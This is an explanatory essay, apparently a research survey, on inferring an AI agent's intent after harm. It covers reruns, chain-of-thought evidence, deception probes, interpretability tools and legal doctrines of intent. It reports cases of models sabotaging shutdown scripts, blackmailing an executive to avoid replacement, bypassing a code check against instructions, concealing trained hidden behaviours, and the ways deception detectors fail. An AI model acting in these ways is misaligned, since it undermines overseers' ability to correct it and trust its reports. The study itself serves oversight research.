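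It is less clear what counts as a bad score. Summerfield and colleagues object that the hint study has no baseline for how often an honest but imperfect reasoner would fail to mention a hint. Using a hint on a multiple-choice question is also minor compared with breaking into a server. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If agents in real incidents behave like this, their reasoning may be most informative about the influences that investigators care about most. But the experiment tested only one model, on 445 logic puzzles.

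Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to contradictory questions and defend it with different arguments. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, in which case at least one of its arguments is a rationalisation.

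An investigator shouldn't conclude much from a chain of thought that never mentions a bad motive. A passage that does mention one is better evidence, but it may have had no influence on what the agent did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Macar and colleagues on models that blackmail people who are about to delete them. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. Someone who only read the transcripts would probably have thought those sentences explained the blackmail.

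### Rerunning the episode with one feature changed

An altered rerun tests whether a suspected motive made a difference. If we think the hospital agent favours short operations, we can give it the same case but tell it that the operation will take one hour instead of six. Model outputs are partly random, so we have to run both versions many times and compare how often the agent postpones the operation.

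A dispute over whether models resist shutdown shows how much this method can settle. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when its instructions warned it about the shutdown and told it to comply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results for twelve of the other models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

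It is tempting to conclude that o3 wanted to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested a duller explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked for the maths and had also asked the model to accept the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

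| What Gemini was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| To expect a shutdown notice and comply with it | 84% |
| That accepting the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything Gemini did except immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to save its work or hand in its answers early. The 7% compliance figure therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the clarified instructions, in 500 runs each.

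Gemini's reasoning supported the same interpretation. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the behaviour was better evidence of a risk of accidents than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

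Palisade had also tried clarifying the instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment and agreed that it worked less well than theirs. A member of Palisade's team replied that Palisade had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. The team member added that, with so many possible prompts, one can always find some that make a particular bad behaviour disappear.

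So the two teams mostly agree about the motive. The last condition in the table comes close to the guaranteed-outcome test. Once the models had finished the maths, they had no reason to avoid the shutdown, and they didn't avoid it. This suggests that they had been avoiding it as a means to finishing the maths. But on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends, so a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its work has intentionally disabled the script, even if it doesn't care about surviving. The reruns cast more doubt on whether the model knew that the user would object.

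They also can't rule out a weak preference for survival. The sentence about precedence removed an ambiguity, but it was also a firmer order. A model that slightly preferred to keep running, but cared more about obeying clear orders, would have produced the same 100%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference remains possible and think this environment is too noisy to measure it. This problem applies to prompt changes generally, because one sentence can affect a model in several ways.

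Changing one feature at a time can also hide a motive. A team that Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. It never added one when the team replaced this information with mundane material, which confirmed that the surveillance was the trigger. To find out why the surveillance mattered, the team removed the ethically troubling details, and the rate fell to 35%. It fell to about 3% only when the team removed several factors together, including the legal risk and the danger to investors.

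Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden did not change the rate by itself, but lowered it from 18% to 13% after the team had removed several other factors. If any one of several motives is enough to produce an action, removing one changes little, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that it played no part. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of Louis, a bomber with two sufficient reasons to plant his bomb, raises the same problem.

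The team also varied the email's recipient. Kimi warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a regulator in 23% and the company's landlords in 11%. If Kimi had acted only out of ethical concern, we would expect it to warn a regulator at least as often as the board. The team inferred that the recipient's financial stake in the company also mattered, which nobody would have learned from the original episode.

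The best reruns start from a prediction that could fail. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating whether bad behaviour reflects bad intent, uses six practice environments, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* outlines one of its cases. In that case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to software, but the check found many old errors that blocked the model's work. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

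If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had honestly thought that it was not supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes have said so when the investigators asked what someone else should do in that position, but it never did. To look for signs that Kimi knew its developer would disapprove, they let it choose how widely a reviewer would look. They expected it to choose a narrow review more often after cheating, but it didn't. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that Kimi might have recognised the test or not understood that a narrow review would protect it.

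### When the model suspects a test

A model that thinks it is in a test may behave differently from one that thinks the consequences are real. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models managed a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed him. Most still did so when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would pursue the same aims. Anthropic's researchers were unsure whether the cause was a desire to survive, a confused belief that surviving served the company, suspicion of the setup, or some combination.

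Claude blackmailed more often when it wrote that it thought the situation was real than when it wrote that it thought it was a test. This is worrying because tests may understate what a model would do in a real situation. But it is weaker evidence than an altered rerun, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model happened to write. Whatever led it to call the situation real may also have led it to blackmail. To find out whether the belief matters, they would have to change only how realistic the scenario looks. Even then, the model's stated belief would be open to the same doubts as the rest of its chain of thought. Kimi, by contrast, behaved almost identically in the investor email experiment whether or not it remarked that it might be in a test.

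Summerfield and colleagues object more broadly that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to achieve its goal, put it under strong pressure, and placed the material for blackmail in front of it. The scenario shows that a model can blackmail someone, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office. Later work partly supports this objection. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Hopman and colleagues, who removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction evidently caused most of the blackmail, but 18% is still a high rate.

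Summerfield and colleagues also think that menacing stories distort how people interpret the results. They suggest comparing the shutdown tests with a model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if that model wavered. This is a fair argument about motive, since both models may just be confused by conflicting instructions. But it doesn't make the shutdown result harmless, because a confused agent can disable a safety mechanism as effectively as a malicious one.

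Anthropic (2026) has since run simulations on models from six developers and separated cases in which a model pursues its own motives from those in which it complies with a user's harmful request. This distinction helps with attribution. If an agent falsifies accounts on a user's instructions, the user's intent is the obvious place to start.

### Questioning the model afterwards

Investigators can also ask the model why it acted as it did. This is quick, and the answer may contain a lead worth checking. But the model generates its explanation as new text based on the record, so it may be no more accurate than a plausible story made up by an outsider who read the same record.

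Researchers can show this by planting words in a model's reply, so that the model appears to have written something it didn't. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) sorts the explanations models give when later asked about such replies. Some models said they had misread the request, others that they had phrased things badly, and others that their safety systems had malfunctioned. Each explanation would sound reasonable to an investigator who didn't know a researcher had written the words.

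A model may also conceal what it does. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a particular country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained the models not to confess, and the models deny the behaviours when asked directly. This shows that a denial can be worthless as evidence, but not that ordinary models hide things, because the researchers produced the concealment on purpose.

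Self-reports can sometimes be informative. When researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 on bad data that made them broadly harmful, the copies rated themselves as more harmful than the original did. Their self-ratings improved after further training reversed the damage. The researchers could not tell whether the models were detecting something about themselves or had only learned to call themselves harmful as part of playing a harmful character. Even an accurate general admission of being harmful would not explain why the hospital's agent postponed one patient.

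A model's explanation of a particular action is best treated as a hypothesis to test with reruns. In the investor email experiment, Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once, and ethical concern had the largest measured effect but was not the motive it cited most. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a way to train models to explain their behaviour better. Investigators find what causes a behaviour by editing the prompt and measuring how the behaviour changes, then train the model to report the causes the experiments supported, the experiments themselves, and the hypotheses that failed.

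One of its examples is a small programming function meant to pick a random number between two limits. A bug lets it return a number as high as 14 when the limits are 5 and 10. The model traced each step of the calculation correctly, but about 87% of the time it then summarised the range as though the bug did not exist. Someone who relied on the summary might have suspected the model of hiding the bug, even though it had just set out the steps that revealed it. An accurate report of this behaviour is useful, but a new incident is a harder test because the model would have to explain behaviour that nobody has yet investigated.

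### What a sound investigation needs

Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs and in what circumstances, instead of relying on vivid examples. They also ask for control conditions, a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and more restraint with words such as "pretending" and "willing". They object to the control condition in a study of models that deliberately underperform. The study told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions in one condition and correct answers in the other, and the models gave more wrong answers in the first. According to Summerfield and colleagues, this comparison can't show whether the models were doing more than following instructions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make similar complaints about research on deception and flattery in models, and add that many studies do too little to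 establish causes.

These demands are harder to meet after a real incident, which happens only once and wasn't designed as an experiment. On 28 July 2026, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious cases. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and the circumstances of use produced them. It also wants to know whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

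Outsiders can't answer such questions from a company's press release. METR proposes that they be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A search of the training data would help even a court that disregards the agent's motives. If the agent had often done the same thing during training, its developer would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

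OpenAI gave the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought for their investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Transcripts are enough for reading the actions and reasoning, but a faithful rerun also needs a copy of the files and systems as they stood when the agent acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that developers routinely save both. These records would still not reproduce the outside services that the agent contacted. Investigators can't repeat the intrusion on Hugging Face's real servers, so they would have to simulate them, perhaps with another language model, and the agents might notice the difference.

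## Inferring intent from a model's internals

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes as it runs. An investigator could therefore examine the computation that put the cardiac patient at the bottom of the list, as well as what the hospital agent did and wrote. She would still have to work out what the numbers mean and whether they amount to an intention.

Suppose she finds a pattern inside the agent that tracks how long each operation will take. She could make three claims about it, each harder to prove than the last:

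- The information was present. From the agent's internal numbers, she can tell a long operation from a short one.
- The agent used it. Without the pattern, the agent would have produced a different schedule.
- The agent was aiming at an outcome. It postponed the patient in order to keep the theatres full.

The patient's notes may also give his religion, and the agent could register that without it affecting the schedule. So finding a piece of information in the agent's internals doesn't show that the agent used it. Showing that the agent used it still wouldn't establish what the agent was aiming for, because an agent told by a doctor to put short operations first would use the length of each operation whether or not it was trying to fill the theatres.

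### Training a probe to detect deception

A linear probe is a simple formula for reading one thing off a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces. Several later studies test the probes that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built for *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). One of their designs works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers take a set of true scientific facts. They put each fact after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to be dishonest.
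2. They run the model on both versions and record the activations at one layer as it processes the fact.
3. A standard statistical procedure chooses a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high in the dishonest versions and low in the honest ones.
4. The researchers apply the same weights to a new conversation and average the scores over the model's reply.
5. They flag any reply that scores above a threshold, which they set so that the probe flags only about 1% of ordinary replies.

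With h for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, the score is:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The 2025 study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1%, according to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

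Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high. Suppose one reply in a thousand is deceptive. Among 100,000 replies, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag about 999 honest ones, so about 93% of its alarms would be false. An alarm is more likely to be correct if investigators have other reasons to suspect that reply.

Because both versions in the training method contain the same true fact and differ only in the instruction, the probe may learn to recognise an instruction to be dishonest instead of dishonesty itself. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this possibility on eight earlier probes. They had models answer factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They measured how often a probe ranks a true answer as more truthful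 than a false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the probe described above scored 0.862 when true answers followed the ordinary prompt and false answers followed the role-play prompt. Its score fell to 0.438 when both followed the role-play prompt. The first score apparently reflected the difference between the prompts more than the difference between true and false answers.

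Another test asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer was given in round brackets, which broke the formatting rule, while a wrong answer, 11, was given in square brackets. The same probe scored 0.170, so it usually rated wrong answers in the requested format as more truthful. Nearly all the other earlier probes also did worse than chance. This matters in an investigation because an agent that has caused harm has often broken an instruction, and a probe that scores disobedience as lying could flag the agent even if it had been candid.

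Better training data can help. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which the true answer disobeyed the instruction, and it scored 0.976 when both kinds of answer followed the role-play prompt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that training on a wider range of writing styles restored near-perfect detection in styles the probes had not seen. But researchers can only correct for the confusions they have thought of. On another model, Gemma 4, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions but only 0.171 on the role-play test.

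*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that existing detectors often fail when researchers move them from one type of lie to another, particularly if the lie can't be inferred from the transcript. An investigator would most want a probe in those cases, since in other cases she could just read the transcript.

### Extracting features from activations

A probe looks only for what its makers trained it to find. If the investigator doesn't know what she is looking for, she can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into simpler parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, d, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

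h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Training pushes most of the amounts, a, to zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call these directions features. A person or another model labels each feature according to what the passages where it is most active seem to have in common. A feature that is active on long operations might be labeled "operation length" even though it tracks difficulty, since difficult operations also tend to be long.

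*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) published in July, introduces a method that doesn't need hand-made labels. Their Jacobian lens translates an activation into words that it tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activation would change the model's final layer, at that point in the text and at every later point. They then average these effects over 1,000 prompts:

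J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in activation)

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J and applies the model's usual last step, which turns the final layer into a probability for each word and so gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model is generally ready to write about, rather than what it happens to write in one context.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One model exploited biases in the scoring system used for training, and the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues call these words signatures of the models' intentions.

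The words could give an investigator a lead that the transcript doesn't contain, but they don't establish that the model intended to trick anyone. A model that writes malicious code may represent "trick" because it plans to trick the user, or because it recognises the kind of code it is writing. The same lens shows a model noticing a bug in code it was asked to read, and nobody would conclude that the model intended that bug. The lens is also limited to concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

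### Steering and removal

To find out whether the model uses a pattern, researchers change the pattern and see what happens. In steering, they first compute a direction, v, for example by subtracting the model's average activation on dishonest replies from its average on honest ones. While the model writes, they add some multiple of v to its activations:

new h = h + αv

The size of α sets the strength of the push. Researchers can also remove a pattern by deleting the part of the activation that lies along its direction, or swap one concept for another.

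Adding a pattern can mislead investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator a tool for steering their AuditBench models, which have hidden behaviours, towards honesty. The steered models often claimed misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. It identified the hidden behaviour in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the models. A confession produced by steering is therefore poor evidence, much like one obtained through leading questions.

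Removing a pattern from a replay of the actual episode is more informative, because it tests whether the behaviour depended on something the model had already represented. When Gurnee and colleagues tested models for misbehaviour, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had detected a test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. This is better evidence that these representations affect behaviour than sorting transcripts by what the model wrote.

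The removal has to be precise, though. Anthropic reports in its summary of the workspace research that when researchers kept Claude from using this whole set of representations, it still talked normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. If the removal makes the hospital agent worse at planning in general, a change in the schedule doesn't show that the agent cared about operation length. The investigator should also remove unrelated patterns of similar size and check that the schedule stays the same.

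To show that the agent was aiming at full theatres, she would also need to apply the guaranteed-outcome test inside the model, by making the agent represent the theatres as certain to be full whatever it did. If it then stopped postponing the patient, that would be good evidence that it had postponed him in order to fill them. She would have to find and change that one expectation without disturbing the others. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps of single concepts are a step in that direction, but they are much simpler than changing what an agent expects its action to achieve.

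### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Investigators can use more than one tool. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored it, and then to conceal that objective. They asked four teams that didn't know the objective to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four succeeded, and contrast this with a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, in which access to only a model's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

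The audit shows that people can find a concealed objective without a confession, but it doesn't show how much the tools that read the model's internals contributed. AuditBench allows a better comparison, because Sheshadri and colleagues ran the same AI investigator with 13 sets of tools. The best tool raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0% without using internals. It had a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

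Internal tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in eight when given features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two text-only tools. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests. The autoencoder found a relevant feature, but the investigator still failed to guess what was wrong.

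These success rates don't measure how often an audit would accuse an innocent model, because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour. The investigator gets ten guesses and can succeed if any one is right, so an investigator that always made ten accusations might do well on this benchmark and be useless to a court. An audit also looks for a general tendency, which wouldn't by itself explain why the hospital's agent postponed one patient.

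### The missing ground truth

To measure how often a deception detector is right, researchers need examples they already know are deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome.

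A model's behaviour can look deceptive when the model has only learned a habit that was rewarded. Smith and colleagues raise this doubt about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. If researchers label this behaviour as deception and a detector doesn't flag it, we don't know whether the detector or the label is wrong.

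Researchers often overcome models' reluctance to deceive by giving them a role, which can make it harder to tell whether a false statement is a lie. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as if it were writing a story. A prompt may even change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, they found it very difficult to get it to drop the claim, which would not be a lie if Gemini had come to believe it.

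Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples. They trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and checked that the beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning. One model has the hidden belief that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but replies that it has no information about the user's gender when asked. A probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.52 on these models, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.85 on lies that the researchers had told models to tell. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which uses the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on the instructed lies and 0.65 on the models with hidden beliefs.

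A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that this selection is circular. Researchers can't certify that a model is lying unless they already have some way to detect the lie.

How researchers build a staged model also affects what their tools find in it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions in which the training had worked. Among the racially biased models, the Jacobian lens showed more bias-related words in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. In one comparison, two models chose the same biased answer to the same question, but the lens showed "minimal" and "minimizing" alongside the patient's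 ethnicity in the more knowledgeable model and only the ethnicity in the other. Among the gender-biased models, those that had kept more of their general conversational ability revealed less. An error rate measured on one set of staged models may therefore be a poor guide to a commercial model that acquired its bias by accident.

If a developer looks inside its agent and finds no intention or anything resembling a plan, that is also weak evidence that there was none. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may often play a certain kind of attack because its search keeps arriving at it, even though no part of the program represents that attack.

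### What a court would need

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence, mainly under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Under *Daubert*, the judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. The evidence must also bear on a question in the case. Many state courts apply a similar test, while some rely mainly on general acceptance.

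The patient's family would first need an expert with access to the exact model that made the schedule. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate probe for every model, including each retrained copy, because activations can mean different things in different models. To recompute the agent's activations, the expert would need the weights in use that day and the full text the agent was processing. She couldn't do this with an ordinary customer's access or with a newer version of the same product. Even if a court ordered the developer to hand over the weights, she would still need the text.

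She would then have to give an error rate. She could cite many for probes, from near-perfect to worse than chance, but all come from tests run under conditions unlike the hospital's. Nobody has measured the rate the judge needs, which is how often the method wrongly detects a harmful aim in a real agent that has caused an accident.

Independent experts have made progress on replication. Cooney and colleagues could find the error in the threshold because the original code was public. Wang and colleagues ran the Jacobian lens on a Llama model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The findings about Claude are harder to check because outsiders don't have its weights. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the views of invited experts such as the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene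 and Lionel Naccache. Their commentary is useful but doesn't replace rerunning the experiment, especially when the developer might be a defendant.

| Method | Known error rate | Independent replication | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | Only on staged examples, and it varies widely | Yes, on open models | That a state associated with deception is present |
| Features and Jacobian lens | None for intent | Partial, on open models | That a concept is present |
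| Steering or removal | None for intent | Partial, on open models | That a pattern affects behaviour |
| Audit for a hidden objective | Success rates, but no rate of false accusations | Limited, mostly on staged models | That a model has a general tendency |

On this evidence, none of these methods meets the Daubert standard as proof that an agent was aiming at a harm. Probes come closest on testing and error rates, but they are designed to detect deception, not intent to harm. The hospital agent could deliberately postpone a patient without deceiving anyone, or lie about it afterwards without having meant him to die. The methods also lack general acceptance. Von Klinski and colleagues call current lie detectors "far from reliable", and Cooney and colleagues conclude that they can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

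Courts often hear imperfect evidence, and a civil claimant usually has to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities. Cooney and colleagues think that a detector with a moderate signal could be useful as one of several auditing tools. But a judge or jury needs to know how weak a signal is to give it the right weight. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem with polygraphs in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), where it upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, noting that scientists disagreed about its reliability.

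A court would be more likely to admit a narrower claim. With the right weights and records, an expert could report how often the agent postponed the patient in a thousand replays, how often it did so after she removed the pattern for operation length, and how often it did so after she removed unrelated patterns instead. The developer's expert could repeat the experiment. If the results held up, a judge might well let the jury hear that the agent's decision depended on the length of the operation. But if the developer's lawyer asked, the expert would have to say she didn't know whether the agent had been trying to keep the theatres full.

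## Laws that require intent and how courts ascribe it

If no expert can tell the court whether the hospital's agent was trying to keep the theatres full, a claim that depends on the agent's intent will probably fail. Ayres and Balkin worry that companies could benefit from this, because many laws make liability depend on a mental state. A company might avoid liability under those laws by replacing an employee with software that has no mental states, or none that anyone can prove.

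Ayres and Balkin propose two solutions. The first is ascribed intent, which the law attributes to an actor by rule, without finding that the actor had it. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to hold the people behind the program to a standard of conduct. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a trustee managing someone's savings, a company that used software for the job would have to meet the same standard.

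With either remedy, the patient's family could sue without an expert on the model's internals. Under the first, they would argue that death is a foreseeable consequence of postponing heart surgery, so the agent intended it. Under the second, they would argue that a careful developer would have tested how the agent ranks urgent patients.

Presuming intent has some odd results. An agent that misread a garbled record would be treated as having intended the patient's death, just like an agent that let the patient die to keep to its schedule. The presumption could even hurt the patient's family. Liability insurance usually excludes injuries that the insured expected or intended, so the hospital's insurer would have a new argument for refusing to pay.

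Both remedies have precedents in the law of people and companies, though some of these fit software better than others.

### Substantial certainty

Ayres and Balkin take presumed intent from the law of intentional torts, such as battery. They cite the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US case law that judges often follow. Under its rule, someone who acts knowing that a result is certain or substantially certain to follow counts as having desired that result. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he had committed a battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not want to hurt her.

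Under this rule, courts presume desire, but the injured person still has to prove knowledge. Ayres and Balkin's version requires only foreseeability, which is much easier to prove. For example, a crash is a foreseeable consequence of driving to work, but hardly any driver is substantially certain of having one.

A court could stay closer to the original rule by asking what the agent itself predicted, as Ashton's definition of oblique intent does. But a language model's predictions are hard to recover, so the court would probably end up asking what the developer knew. Developers often know quite a lot about how often their products fail. Suppose tests show that the hospital agent makes a fatal error once in every 100,000 schedules, and hospitals are going to use it for a million. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one death is:

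1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits the rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group of people in one place. Without this limit, the rule would mean that the developer intended to kill people, and so did any company that builds enough tunnels to expect a fatal accident. The limited rule still covers a manager who installs an update knowing that one particular patient cannot survive it, but not a developer who knows only an error rate.

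### Contracts made by programs

Contract law suits software better because it mostly ignores what people privately think. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man who had been drinking signed an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000 and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because the buyer had reasonably taken it seriously. A program can make such a commitment as easily as a person can. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of its terms.

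So if a hospital's purchasing agent orders heart valves, the supplier can hold the hospital to the order without asking what the agent meant. But this rule protects people who rely on what someone else appears to have agreed to, and the cardiac patient didn't rely on anything the agent wrote.

Even in contract law, the outcome sometimes depends on what a party actually knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off outside market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. B2C2 might have lost its windfall under the law of mistake if it had known of the other side's mistake, but no human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened.

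In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and believed. He had set an extreme price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data, and the majority did not find that he had been trying to exploit anyone's mistake. B2C2 won its contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

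The majority could look to the programmer because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it followed the rules he had written and always did the same thing with the same inputs. The hospital agent's developer wrote no rule about cardiac patients, so a court would learn much less about the schedule from what its engineers thought. A court could ask Lord Mance's question about a language model as easily as about B2C2's program.

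### Employees and companies

Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer usually has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The doctrine seems to suit AI agents well, because a hospital that replaces a scheduling clerk with software gets the same work done and creates the same kind of risk. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used a program instead of a person.

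However, an employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a wrong, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of negligence or malice, as it does a clerk. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they* (Voss, 2026), a software developer's survey of the legal arguments, reports law professor Gabriel Weil's view that this route is unavailable because models are neither people nor employees. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer is too rough at the door but not if he abandons his post to assault a romantic rival. The two assaults differ largely in the bouncer's motive. So even a court willing to treat the hospital's agent as an employee might have to ask what the agent was trying to do, which is the question the analogy was supposed to avoid.

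Roman law had a rule for agents who were not legal persons. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master who gave a slave a fund to trade with was liable to the slave's creditors up to the value of the fund, or in full if he had ordered the transaction. A similar rule might work for software that buys and sells with a fixed budget. It is harder to see how it would help a patient, because there is no comparable fund to limit liability when an agent causes a death.

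Courts also attribute mental states to companies, for example by treating a senior officer's intent as the company's own. This does not help the family if no officer of the developer had the required intent.

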